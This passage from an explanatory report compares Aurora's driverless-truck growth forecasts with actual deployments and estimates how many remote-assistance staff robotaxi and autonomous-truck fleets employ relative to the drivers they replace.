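The number of remote workers will depend heavily on how fast fleets grow, so the reliability of companies' growth forecasts matters. Aurora has made the most specific ones. Briefly's *Aurora will have 'hundreds' of driverless trucks on the road* reports that the company promised to launch in 2024 but began in April 2025. Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025) counted five driverless trucks that October. Urmson spoke that month of deploying hundreds in 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) set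 the target at more than 200 by the end of 2026.

Independent forecasters were too optimistic as well. *Aurora Innovation poised for sharp revenue takeoff through 2030* (Jain and Rajput, 2026) reported that analysts on average expected Aurora to end 2025 with 15 trucks. Aurora had ten driverless trucks that December, though the analysts may also have been counting trucks that were not driverless.

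| Forecast for Aurora | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless launch in 2024 | Before the launch | Late April 2025, with an observer in the driver's seat from mid-May |
| 200,000 to 250,000 driverless miles a year | By October 2025 | Over 250,000 in about nine months, nearly all with that observer |
| "Hundreds" of driverless trucks in 2026 | October 2025 | 20 to 25 expected in service in the third quarter, and more than 20 others built by late October |
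| Production at a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by October 2026 | July 2026 | Moved to early December |

The production forecast comes from Trucking Dive. Three months later, Aurora blamed the delay on late hardware and quality checks at its partners' factories, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026). The observer returned because a truck manufacturer requested it. Neither setback was a publicly reported failure of the driving software, so a forecast based only on how quickly the software improves would not have predicted either.

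Aurora could still just reach its target of 200 trucks. If it had 25 in service in late October and 20 more ready, it needed another 155 in about nine weeks. It would add roughly 80 at the planned rate of 20 a week from early December, so it would have had to add the other 75 in November.

Robotaxi launches have slipped by similar amounts. Nuro, Lucid and Uber moved the opening of their Bay Area service from 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. These delays last months, which is shorter than sceptics might expect, but all involve small fleets.

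To reach its forecast of 30,000 trucks by the end of 2030, Aurora would have to build an average of nearly 7,500 a year. If it kept building 1,000 a year, it would have about 4,200. Aurora is counting on its third generation of hardware, due in 2027, to make the faster pace possible, and Charger Logistics has agreed to take 500 trucks in 2027 and 2028. Even with 4,200 trucks, requests per truck would have to fall 21-fold to keep the total workload level. That is far easier than the 150-fold fall needed with 30,000 trucks, but still a lot to achieve in four years.

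Robotaxi companies' statements suggest that they will keep employing remote staff. Tesla told Markey that it would keep building up its remote assistance operations as its service grows. Waymo plans a mix of local and international centres as it expands around the world. None of the seven companies predicted an end to remote assistance in its letter. Estimating when it might end would require knowing the current request rate, how fast that rate is falling and how much of the work is unrelated to driving. No company has published all three.

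### Jobs at the desk and jobs at the wheel

Even if the number of remote workers grows for years, it will remain much smaller than the number of drivers needed to do the vehicles' work. Driving Waymo's four million miles a week would take about 6,700 people, each driving 40 hours at 15 mph. Staffing its 70 remote posts day and night takes about 290 full-time employees.

Aurora has not published a supervision ratio, so the estimates for trucks below use robotaxi ratios. They assume that each truck covers 4,000 miles a week, slightly less than Aurora's trucks cover for Werner, and that a human driver would cover 2,000. Aurora's supervisors work 12-hour shifts that average 42 hours a week, so staffing one post around the clock takes four people.

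| Fleet | Full-time drivers for the same miles | Remote assistants employed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 6,700 | About 290 |
| 4,200 trucks, one assistant on duty per 40 | 8,400 | 420 |
| 30,000 trucks, one per 40 | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 trucks, one per 10 | 60,000 | 12,000 |

The miles don't measure job losses, because some of the freight and many of the taxi trips may be new, and hub-to-hub trucking still needs local drivers. But a company with 30,000 trucks would employ as many assistants as the drivers they replaced only if it had one on duty for every two trucks, which would defeat the purpose of removing the driver.

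A legal minimum for staffing could preserve more of the jobs. China's limit of three vehicles per remote safety officer was partly meant to protect taxi drivers' livelihoods, and regulators have since loosened it, according to Human Progress. At the original ratio, 30,000 trucks would require 40,000 assistants, most of whom would have very little to do.

More of the new work is likely to be at the depots. Waymo told Markey that its assistants are a small part of the staff who support its cars, and that it brings hundreds of jobs to the cities it serves, including jobs for mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards. The number of those jobs depends mostly on how many cars need charging, cleaning and repair.
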